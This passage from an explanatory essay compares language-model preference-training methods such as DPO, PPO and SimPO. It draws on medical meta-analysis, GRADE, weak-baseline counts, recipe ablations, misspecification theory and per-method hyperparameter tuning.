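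When studies of both kinds exist, statisticians can check the indirect estimate against the direct one. They call agreement between the two consistency, or coherence. Bucher and colleagues ran this check on two treatments that prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. One was TMP-SMX, which combines the antibiotics trimethoprim and sulphamethoxazole, and the other combined dapsone with pyrimethamine.

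The indirect estimate was an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of TMP-SMX (95% interval 0.21 to 0.65), where 1 means no difference. The direct trials gave a risk ratio of 0.64 (interval 0.45 to 0.90). Bucher and colleagues concluded that the direct trials suggested a much smaller benefit. The difference between the two estimates had a p-value of 0.11, so chance could plausibly explain it.

Part of the gap may also come from using different measures. A risk ratio divides one probability by another, while an odds ratio divides one set of odds, $p/(1-p)$, by another. If 40% of patients fell ill on one drug and 20% on the other, the same data would give a risk ratio of 0.50 and an odds ratio of 0.375.

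Röver and Friede (2022), in *Using the bayesmeta R package for Bayesian random-effects meta-regression*, reanalysed the 22 trials with odds ratios throughout. Fourteen of them had compared one of the two treatments with a third, inhaled pentamidine, which serves as the shared baseline. Röver and Friede report logarithms, which convert to these odds ratios:

| Evidence | Trials | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
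|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 1.06 |
| Indirect | 14 | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Both together | 22 | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.78 |

The two estimates are close on a common scale, but both are so imprecise that the underlying odds ratios could differ by a factor of three in either direction.

The indirect interval is narrower than the direct one, even though by the four-to-one rule the 14 indirect trials (nine on one side and five on the other) are worth only about three direct ones. The rule assumes that trials of the same comparison differ only by chance, and the eight direct trials didn't agree well. The most precise of them found no real difference between the drugs, while another found an odds ratio of about 0.09. This spread widened the direct interval and probably also explains why the combined estimate is closer to 1 than either the direct or the indirect estimate. The joint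 analysis assumes the same amount of variation for all 22 trials, which seems to give the most precise direct trial more weight.

One pair of drugs can't show how reliable the method is in general. *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* (Song et al., 2011) compares direct and indirect estimates in 112 networks containing 1,552 trials. The two estimates differed significantly in 16 networks, or 14%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Disagreement was more common in networks with few trials and in those with subjectively judged outcomes. Both conditions also arise in preference training, where a method may have one study behind it and the outcome is often a judge's opinion of which answer is better.

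Medicine's record therefore supports a limited use of indirect evidence. Indirect evidence usually agrees roughly with direct evidence, but when it doesn't, the calculation doesn't show it. Bucher and colleagues say that researchers should seek direct comparisons, and they offer their method for cases where none exist.

### From three treatments to a network

Network meta-analysis extends the same idea to many treatments. Each treatment is a point, and a line joins any two that a study has compared directly. *Network Meta-Analysis* (Davies and Galla, 2022) shows a network of nine heart attack treatments and 50 trials. Nine treatments make 36 possible pairs, but the model needs only the average effects of eight treatments relative to the ninth, and the other 28 comparisons follow by subtraction.

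Suppose study $i$ compares methods $a$ and $b$, whose average gains over the reference are $d_a$ and $d_b$. The standard model for the difference it observes is

$$y_i = (d_a - d_b) + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2), \quad e_i \sim N(0, \sigma_i^2).$$

The term $e_i$ is chance error within the study, and $u_i$ is a real departure from the average due to the study's patients and procedures. The typical size of these departures is $\tau$. The simpler fixed-effect model sets $\tau$ to zero. For training methods, this would mean that SimPO's true lead over DPO is the same for every model and dataset, which is hard to believe given how much the leads vary in Meng's and Li's results.

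A network model fits all the comparisons together, so its estimates are always consistent with each other. Analyzing each pair separately can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which makes it impossible to choose a winner.

It also combines direct and indirect evidence. Add a third invented paper, whose team trained X and Y side by side and found Y ahead by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.5. The direct estimate of X's lead is −1, and the indirect estimate from papers A and B is 2. The usual weights are one divided by the variance of each estimate, so the direct estimate counts twice as much:

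$$\frac{-1/2.25 + 2/4.5}{1/2.25 + 1/4.5} = 0.$$

The combined result is a tie, with a standard error of 1.2 and an interval from −2.4 to 2.4.

A careful analyst would test whether the two estimates are consistent before combining them. They differ by 3 points, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{2.25 + 4.5}$, or 2.6. The difference would have to be more than 5 points to be statistically significant, so the estimates pass the test even though they favour different methods. Such tests often miss real inconsistency, so passing one is weak evidence that the studies should be combined.

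Network meta-analysis is now routine in medicine but still contested. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, Welton and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 count of about 2,850 publications. It also reports that when Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence drafted guidelines on depression, 23 Members of Parliament signed a motion calling the technique a flawed methodology, and 45 organisations urged the institute not to base recommendations on it.

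Ades and colleagues defend the technique, but they think its users tolerate too much variation between studies. Even if the studies are a fair sample from one distribution of effects, large between-study variation ($\tau$) makes each estimate less accurate and can make direct and indirect evidence disagree by chance alone. The risk is greatest when a comparison has few trials, and most comparisons have only one or two. They recommend asking narrow questions, with one dose of a drug and one type of patient.

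The equivalent for training methods would be to admit only studies that use, say, models of about the same size, the same preference data and the same test. That would make transitivity much more plausible, but it would leave very few studies, perhaps one per method.

### GRADE

Medicine also has a standard way to say how much confidence an estimate deserves. GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

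- **Risk of bias:** the studies have flaws in design or conduct, such as outcome assessors who knew which patients got the drug.
- **Inconsistency:** studies of the same comparison differ by more than chance would explain.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes are not the ones that the decision concerns.
- **Imprecision:** the interval is wide enough to include answers that would lead to different decisions.
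- **Publication bias:** studies with disappointing results have probably stayed unpublished.

A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. They must give a reason for each change, so that a reader who disagrees can see which judgement to dispute.

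Chaimani and colleagues explain that reviewers grading a network begin by rating each direct comparison. An indirect estimate starts at the lower rating of the two comparisons it depends on. If the trials of one drug against placebo rate high and those of another rate moderate, the indirect comparison of the drugs starts at moderate. A wide interval or doubts about transitivity can lower it further. A combined estimate can also lose a level if its direct and indirect parts disagree. GRADE's term for this is "incoherence"; "inconsistency" refers to disagreement among studies of the same pair.

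Lowering the grade does not change the estimate. In the invented example, a reviewer who suspected that paper A had under-tuned DPO might grade the evidence for X's 2-point lead as low, but the summary would still report a 2-point lead. Ades and colleagues note that analysts who have to recommend a treatment are more inclined to adjust the estimate for a suspected bias. They also advise threshold analysis, which calculates how far the evidence would have to shift to change the recommendation. Here the threshold is 2 points, because X has no lead if DPO's shortfall was at least 2 points larger in paper A than in paper B. How much this matters depends on how often, and by how much, baselines fall short of their potential.

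### A count of weak baselines

Recent evidence on this comes from graph machine learning, which trains models on networks of linked items such as molecules or citations. Papers in this field repeatedly report results for the same older methods on the same datasets. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to find the results tables in papers and copy the scores into a database. The 15 October 2026 snapshot contains 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

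In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a score significantly worse than one that another paper had already recorded for it on the same dataset. Of the individual results that Ritzert could compare, 16.8% had a significantly better earlier value, and 24.8% had one when later papers also counted. The share of papers affected can be much higher than the share of results because a paper contains many results and only one has to fall short. If every result had an independent 16.8% chance of falling short, a paper with six comparable results would have a two-in-three chance of containing at least one that did.

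The count also depends on how differences were tested. If both papers gave a standard deviation, Ritzert used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, at the 5% level. If only one did, a difference counted as significant when the other paper's score lay outside the 95% interval of the paper that did. If neither did, any difference counted as significant. About a fifth of recent papers report no standard deviations, so this last rule could inflate the count. When the number of repeated runs was unknown, Ritzert assumed four, which makes differences harder to establish if the true number was higher.

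The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. A popular method may have dozens of recorded scores on one dataset, and some will be higher by luck. If 20 papers ran equally good versions of a method, each would have about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a given result. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. They are not independent here, because they share one of the two scores, but making more comparisons still raises the chance of a false alarm.

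Other limitations could bias the count in either direction. The database matches methods by name, so it may treat a basic version and one with extra components as the same method. It may also mix results from different test procedures. In ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the system found only 63.9% of the results it should have. Some of the missing results were presumably better values that would have raised the count.

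The size of the shortfalls is more worrying than their number. For each weak result, Ritzert calculated how much of the gap to the best known score would have closed if the paper had used the better value from the literature. If a paper gives a baseline 70, another paper recorded 75 for it, and the best method scores 80, half the gap closes. In 38.5% of cases, at least half the gap closed. On a benchmark for long-range connections in graphs, the original paper under-reported the performance of a simple network called GCN, which later matched the best methods on one of the datasets. Until then, the gains of the newer graph transformers looked larger than they were.

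None of these papers is about preference training, so their percentages don't apply to it. The general problem still applies, because an indirect comparison works only if a method's name refers to the same thing in both papers. In Ritzert's data, the same name often refers to different things, even on fixed datasets with agreed measures. DPO's score has more room to vary because it also depends on the starting model, the preference data and the judge.

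One response is to widen the interval. Suppose that DPO's shortfall varies between papers with a standard deviation of 2 points. Adding $2^2$ for each of the two papers raises the total variance from 4.5 to 12.5. The standard error of X's lead rises from 2.1 to 3.5, and the interval becomes −4.9 to 8.9. This interval reflects the uncertainty better than the original, but it still assumes that shortfalls are unrelated to the merits of the new method. If weak methods get published only when compared with weak baselines, the subtraction will tend to favour the worse method, and widening the interval won't correct that bias.

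A reader could also replace a suspiciously low baseline with the best value from the literature. Ritzert's leaderboard makes this easy for graph methods, and weak baselines were less common on a group of datasets that already had a maintained leaderboard. The replacement is safe only if the two papers used the same conditions. Otherwise it reintroduces the differences in model, data and evaluation that the within-paper comparison had removed.

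### What meta-analysis could add to machine learning

Henderson and Brunskill (2018), in *Distilling Information from a Flood*, proposed that machine learning adopt systematic reviews and meta-analysis, which had not caught on in the field at the time. They saw the constant reuse of baselines as an opportunity, since pooled results could show how a method's performance varies with implementation, dataset and hyperparameters. They also expected pooled baseline scores to be somewhat too low, because researchers have an incentive to find conditions in which the baseline does badly, and Ritzert's count is consistent with this.

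The best argument for combining separate studies is that if several teams with their own code all find that a method helps, its advantage probably doesn't depend on a detail of one team's software. A single controlled study can't rule out that dependence, because it tests only one implementation of each method. AlgoPerf's organisers had to work hard to stop code quality from affecting their results. Henderson and Brunskill say the field gives little reward for reviews that combine studies, as conferences may reject them for lack of novelty, especially if they confirm what people already believed.

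Published results in preference training pose a further obstacle because they usually compare newer methods with DPO. Many papers test several variants at once, but they can't show whether indirect comparisons through DPO agree with direct ones, because the scores within a single paper are always consistent with each other. If X beats DPO by 5 and Y beats DPO by 3 in the same table, X must beat Y by 2 in that table. Testing consistency requires a separate study of X against Y, preferably by a team that invented neither.

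## The case for judging whole recipes and stated conditions instead of algorithms

Some people in the field doubt that a general ranking of algorithms is worth having, whether it comes from controlled studies or indirect comparisons. They point out that a developer chooses a whole recipe, including the data, the reward model and the order of the training stages, and that the algorithm may matter less than the rest. A related view is that the claim "X beats DPO" is incomplete without the conditions under which X wins.

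### Four ingredients of preference training

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied in turn the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the unlabelled prompts for which PPO generates answers. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT. They scored each trained model by its overall average on eleven benchmarks in six categories (factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following). The starting model averaged 56.8.

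Running DPO on 14 different preference datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. Much of that range comes from two sets of votes by volunteers on the Chatbot Arena website, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. Without them, the range is 56.2 to 61.0. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers separately on several qualities. It has 60,908 pairs and scored higher than two web-scraped datasets of 500,000 pairs each.

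They then compared the algorithms on five of the datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same labelled pairs as DPO and drew PPO's prompts from the same dataset. No dataset had more than 60,908 pairs. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
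| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had a higher overall average on every dataset, by a mean of 0.7 points, with a p-value just under 0.05 in a paired t-test. The category averages are less dependable. PPO's average safety gain was 2.3 points, but without Chatbot Arena it becomes a 0.2-point loss. Truthfulness fell on four datasets but rose on UltraFeedback, the one a developer would be most likely to use. Coding was the only one of these four categories that improved on all five datasets.

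The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Two datasets picked at random from these five differ by 2.9 points on average under DPO, about four times the gap between the algorithms. Even a small change in labelling had as large an effect as changing the algorithm. Training on UltraFeedback gave 60.3 when a single overall rating decided which answer was preferred and 61.0 when the average of the separate ratings decided it.

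Changing the reward model and the prompts had mixed effects. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a 5-point gain on GSM8K. Training on prompts from GSM8K's training set, with a large reward model, raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. But adding math and coding prompts to the general mixture slightly lowered the overall average.

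Ivison and colleagues rank data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Lambert, who worked on the study, broke the improvement into steps in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. DPO on the noisier HH-RLHF data added 1.3 points to the starting model's score, switching to UltraFeedback data added another 2.9, and switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2.

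Those shares depend on the order of the steps. The table covers both algorithms on equal-sized samples of both datasets, so we can compare the two orders. Going from DPO on HH-RLHF to PPO on UltraFeedback adds 4.4 points. If the developer changes the data first, the data contributes 3.2 points and PPO 1.2. If the developer changes the algorithm first, PPO contributes 0.1 points and the data 4.3. PPO's contribution therefore depends on the dataset, even within one study with one starting model.

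The order of importance also changed when the starting model was Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 2. Prompts had been the least important ingredient, but here they made the largest difference. After the same kind of SFT, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. (The paper's text says that DPO did better than PPO here, but its table has PPO ahead.) Adding the math and coding prompts then cut the average to 58.9, because the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

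All this is good evidence that the rest of the recipe can outweigh the choice between PPO and DPO, but weaker evidence about how much the two algorithms differ in performance. Ivison and colleagues chose their settings in pilot runs on only two of the datasets, and they do not report how much results vary between seeds. Training time also matters, because a developer could use the time saved by DPO to get better data. On UltraFeedback, DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days after about ten hours of reward model training.

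### Recipes in 2026

That study had one round of preference training after SFT, but recipes have since become much longer. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, used SFT, then a reward model, then PPO. In 2024, Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 used SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and then repeated both.

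Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one general model, a technique called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model writes an answer, a specialist in that subject supplies probabilities for each token, and training moves the general model's probabilities towards the specialist's. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten specialists. GLM-5 instead went through three successive stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use.

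Small models have long recipes too. *Limite 1B* (2026) used distillation from a larger model, then one epoch of DPO with a correction for answer length, then alternating rounds of reinforcement learning and SFT. SFT added new abilities but disturbed the behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, so the developers averaged the weights from before and after SFT. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) used SFT, on-policy distillation and a final stage of reinforcement learning that included human feedback. Since one recipe can contain both DPO and reinforcement learning, a developer often has to decide where to use each rather than which is better.

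An early stage can also change how well a later one works. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe two SFT models from their work on the open model Olmo 3. The one that scored lower after SFT was far better after DPO, so a team that picked the best model at each stage would have discarded the better recipe. Geng and Lambert give no figures, so this is an anecdote, though a first-hand one.

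They do give figures for a related experiment with Tülu 3 8B, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K beforehand:

| Further training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model | 70.3% |
| SFT on answers from a 1-billion-parameter model | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the larger model's answers to the smaller model's | 81.5% |

Training the model to imitate either set of answers with SFT made it worse, but training it on the contrast between them with DPO helped. A dataset's quality therefore depends on the training method, which complicates the slogan that data matters more than algorithms. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists how to combine training stages among the field's open problems.

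### The argument from adoption

Controlled experiments on long recipes are hard, so one might look instead at what the leading laboratories use, since they have plenty of compute and a strong commercial reason to choose well. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert asks why DPO comes up so rarely at the frontier when it is simple and many good models have used it. He suggests that most laboratories have the engineers to use other methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He also lists recent models that used DPO or a related method, including Olmo 3, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2.

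A laboratory's choice of method shows that the method ran at full scale on real data without breaking, and that the people responsible thought the result good enough to release. Academic studies on small models can't show that. But the choice reveals little about how the alternative would have done, because laboratories seldom publish a second version of the same model with only the algorithm changed. Interconnects reports off-the-record claims that PPO beats DPO by well over 5% on average, but notes that the people making them didn't say which tests the comparisons used.

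Laboratories also choose methods for reasons other than the quality of the final model. Lambert and Timbers explain the spread of multi-teacher distillation partly by its convenience for large organisations, since separate teams can train specialists in parallel. A laboratory with three researchers doesn't need to divide the work this way. DPO's popularity among academics is just as hard to interpret, because it is also cheaper and simpler to run.

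Meta's switch from PPO to DPO is not enough to rank the two algorithms. Llama 2, in 2023, went through several rounds of PPO. A year later, Llama 3 went through six rounds that used DPO and no online reinforcement learning, with the reward model only filtering answers. The starting model and other parts of the procedure had changed too, so DPO may simply have suited the new recipe better.

Laboratories also read each other's reports and hire each other's staff, so ten adoptions of a method are not ten independent tests of it. Adoption is a reasonable guide for a developer whose model, budget and staff resemble the adopter's, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm alone. To strengthen that evidence, the laboratory would have to publish a comparison from its own pipeline, which would be a controlled study.

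### Naming the conditions

PPO beat DPO by 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. These results don't conflict if each is reported with its conditions, but such claims are much more useful when a theory predicts which conditions matter. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers such a theory for DPO and two-stage RLHF, which uses a separate reward model.

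They assume that each answer has a true reward $r^*$ and that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with that reward. They judge a trained model by its value, the penalised objective both methods are meant to maximise, computed with the true reward instead of a learned one.

In the first part of the analysis, both methods have unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. This leaves out everything that makes PPO difficult in practice, so the results concern two-stage training in general, not PPO as people run it. The only remaining source of error is misspecification, where no setting of a model's weights can represent what it is supposed to learn. The reward model may be unable to represent $r^*$, and the language model may be unable to represent the best possible policy $\pi^*$ (a policy is a model's rule for assigning probabilities to answers).

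| | Reward model can represent $r^*$ | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent $\pi^*$** | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

A small example from their proofs shows how a limited language model hurts DPO. Of three possible answers, the first two have a true reward of 1 and the third has a true reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The language model has an unusual constraint that puts the log-probability of the third answer exactly halfway between those of the other two, so it can't make both good answers likely and the bad one unlikely.

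DPO fits the policy to preference data in which the two good answers are equally popular and each usually beats the bad one. Raising the first good answer above the bad one forces the second below the bad one by the same amount, so the DPO loss is lowest when all three are equally likely, and the model gives the bad answer a third of the time. RLHF learns the correct reward and then searches for the best policy the language model can represent. When $\beta$ is small, that policy concentrates on one good answer and rarely gives the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that gives the first answer 95% of the time and the bad one 5% has a value of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for DPO's policy.

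If the reward model has the same limitation and the language model has none, the reward that best fits the preferences is the same for every answer. RLHF then has nothing to optimise and returns the reference model, which has a value of 0.67. DPO doesn't need a reward model, so it finds the best policy, which almost never gives the bad answer and has a value of 0.96.

When the reward model and the language model are both limited, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on which model distorts the reward less. If the two models can represent exactly the same set of rewards, RLHF and DPO learn the same policy. Online DPO, which gets new preference labels for the language model's current answers during training, can then beat both. But Shi and colleagues construct a case with a good reward model and a limited language model in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling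 scheme designed to help it.

They think the language model usually has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a language model trained with DPO has to set the probability of each token. The right probability depends on everything that might follow, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write it.

This difference also matters when preference data are limited, even if both models could represent their targets perfectly. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task with two-token answers, where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward learner can reduce its average squared error on reward differences to order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. DPO does worse because its first-token probabilities also have to account for the second token, which spreads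 its target over all $d$ features.

With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, $k \log d$ is about 345, so the reward learner's error would be around a third of DPO's if the unknown constants were equal. However, this result requires a reward learner that finds the best set of at most $k$ features, which is computationally hard. A faster learner has a weaker guarantee, with error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. With a million pairs that is 0.019, compared with 0.001 for DPO's lower limit, so the theorem doesn't prove that the faster learner beats DPO, though it may still do better than its guarantee.

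To test the theory, Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the language model by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the language model was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak or when both were. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, especially with fewer pairs. The results fit the theory, but the models are tiny by current standards, and the experimenters created the conditions the theory describes.

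### Confounded causes and endless conditions

Critics of the recipe view say that it gives up on explanation. If one recipe beats another and they differ in data, reward model and algorithm, nobody knows which change helped or can predict what will happen when the next team replaces a part. This matters to developers, though not to people who only want to use the finished model. Developers can get part of the answer by changing one ingredient inside the recipe they actually plan to use, as Ivison's team did.

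Changing one ingredient at a time still misses ingredients that work well only in combination, such as the SFT model that looked worse until DPO improved it. Testing every combination catches them, but the number of runs grows quickly. Two options for each of four ingredients make 16 recipes, before any tuning or repeated seeds. Most teams will test a few combinations and have to guess about the rest.

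Stated conditions have the opposite problem, because there is no natural limit on how many can be added. Whenever a method loses, its supporters can say that the model was too small or the data too noisy. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and a claim that holds in only one of them is of little use to anyone working under the others.

This complaint also applies to the theory of misspecification. Shi and colleagues cite the Llama results of Ivison's team as a case where RLHF wins because the reward model is good, and an early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues as one where DPO wins because the reward model is weak. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody had measured whether either reward model could represent people's true preferences. If we infer that from which method won, we can't also use it to predict which method will win.

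Measuring a reward model's accuracy before training the language model may not predict how well the language model will perform. Ivison and colleagues tested two 13-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench, which measures whether reward models prefer the better answer. One scored 79.8 and the other 61.0, but the language models trained with them averaged 61.6 and 62.2, respectively. RewardBench may simply cover different prompts from those used in training, but then a developer would need a better test before the theory could guide a decision.

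Supporters of stated conditions can accept most of this and still defend a modest version of their view. A condition belongs in a claim if someone can check it before training and if there is evidence or a good argument that it changes the result. The claim should start with the conditions of the study and widen only as further tests succeed. Based on Ivison's results, one could start with the claim that PPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback when training started from Tülu 2 13B, while taking roughly nine times as long to train. PPO's 0.8-point lead from Llama 3 8B, with a reward model the same size as the language model, extends the claim to a second starting model, but not yet to a 70-billion-parameter model or to a developer who has only nine hours for training.

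## Whether equal tuning removes the reported differences

Researchers who state the conditions of a claim should also state how they tuned each method. The approach that takes the least effort is to use identical settings for every method, including the learning rate and $\beta$. Researchers can instead use the published defaults that each method's inventors recommend, which shows what a developer who tunes nothing can expect. They can also give each method an equal search budget, measured in trials or compute, and keep its best setting. Or they can search until more trials stop helping and report each method's best result. This last approach comes closest to comparing well-tuned methods, though nobody can be sure that the search went on long enough.

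### The same β in different losses

Using identical settings is fair only if each setting has the same effect in every method, and $\beta$ doesn't. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies the difference between two log-ratios, each summed over the tokens in an answer. SimPO uses the average per token instead. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the summed difference is 200 times the average one, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 in DPO has about the same effect as a $\beta$ of 2 in SimPO, leaving aside DPO's reference model and SimPO's margin. In IPO, training moves the gap between the log-ratios towards a target of $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 500 when $\beta$ is 0.001.

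Sometimes even the name of the method doesn't show what $\beta$ does. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO did best with a $\beta$ of 0 in two of its three set-ups. In the usual DPO loss, a $\beta$ of 0 makes the loss 0.69 for every pair whatever the model does, so the model would learn nothing. The paper describes $\beta$ as a weight that keeps the model close to the SFT model, so it presumably used a different formula.

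Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each of eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and the best values ranged from 0.0003 to 1.0. Any value shared by all eight would have been far from the best for some of them.

### A separate search for each method

The eight methods were DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and the less common APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, and trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They also trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on math. They ran SFT on each pretrained model before applying any of the methods. They planned to try at least six values of $\beta$ with four learning rates for each method, and the study took about 651 GPU-days.

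ORPO and ASFT needed changes before they could be included in the comparison, because both combine SFT and preference training in one stage and neither has a $\beta$. The team first gave them a separate SFT stage. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8 to 24.1 and ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4, while DPO scored 23.4. The team then added a $\beta$ to each loss. With $\beta$ tuned, ORPO gained 3.5 points and ASFT 8.3 in the main Llama 3.1 8B set-up, which used different SFT data. On summarisation, ORPO gained 7.0 points and ASFT 43.4.

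Comparing the original ORPO with DPO would therefore have put DPO almost 9 points ahead, whereas the modified ORPO roughly matched DPO. It is debatable whether the modified version is still ORPO, since it adds the separate SFT stage that ORPO's inventors wanted to avoid. The result is good evidence about ORPO's preference term, but a developer who runs ORPO as published shouldn't expect the higher score.

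These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The published search ranges imply the number of settings for each method.

| Method | Settings tried | Best $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of best three | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 24 | 0.5 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| IPO | 18 | 0.001 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 7 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
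| DPO | 18 | 0.003 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| NCA | 36 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 0.003 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | 24 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

SimPO led DPO by only 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, about one standard deviation of either score. Meng and colleagues had reported a lead of 4.4 points when both methods started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and slightly larger leads with Mistral. Better tuning of DPO may well explain much of the drop, but the two studies also used different starting models and preference data.

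The search budgets weren't equal. SimPO had one learning rate in this set-up, and DPO and IPO had three because the team skipped the lowest value after seeing their scores fall as the rate came down. But the bottom four methods in the table had 24 to 36 settings each and the top four had 7 to 24, so a bigger search can't explain why the top four won.

The AlpacaEval scores are also the highest that each search produced on AlpacaEval itself. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the mean of the best three settings is useful. ORPO ranks first by its best setting but last of the top four by that mean. A developer who can run only a few trials might do better with IPO or SimPO.

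Tuning did not remove every difference among the leading methods. On Mistral 7B, SimPO beat IPO by 22.3 to 15.9 on Arena-Hard, and their 95% intervals don't overlap, but IPO led by 24.5 to 23.1 on AlpacaEval 2. The paper's title calls the differences a blur, which fits the Llama results better than the Mistral ones. The summarisation results did not separate the methods, because seven of the eight won 90% to 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and ASFT won 87%.

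### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The gap in the middle of the table follows a difference between the losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four have pointwise losses, which push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. (The formula given for Cal-DPO also contains a pairwise term, so the division isn't perfectly clean.)

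Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the pattern with a permutation test. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. If the type of loss made no difference, the actual split would be no more likely than any other to produce the largest gap between the group averages. For Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the largest gap on each of the four measures, which gives a p-value of 1 in 70, or 0.014, the smallest this test allows. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it did so on two of the four. The p-value is valid only if the team chose this division before seeing the scores, and the four results are not independent because they come from the same eight models.

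Comparisons that keep the scoring rule fixed and change only the type of loss give better evidence. With a scoring rule from another method, AlphaPO, 14-billion-parameter models averaged 31.6% on six math tests with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss. At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 29.5% and 29.2%. With a third scoring rule, the pairwise loss led by 0.9 and 0.3 points.

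The proposed explanation concerns prompts whose answers all get high scores or all get low ones. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. With $\beta$ set to 1, the pairwise logistic loss is $-\log\sigma(3-1)$, or 0.13, and ASFT's pointwise loss is $-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1)$, or 1.36. If training lowers both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays at 0.13 but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63, even though the model ranks the answers as before. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's limited capacity to shift scores up or down, which leaves less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

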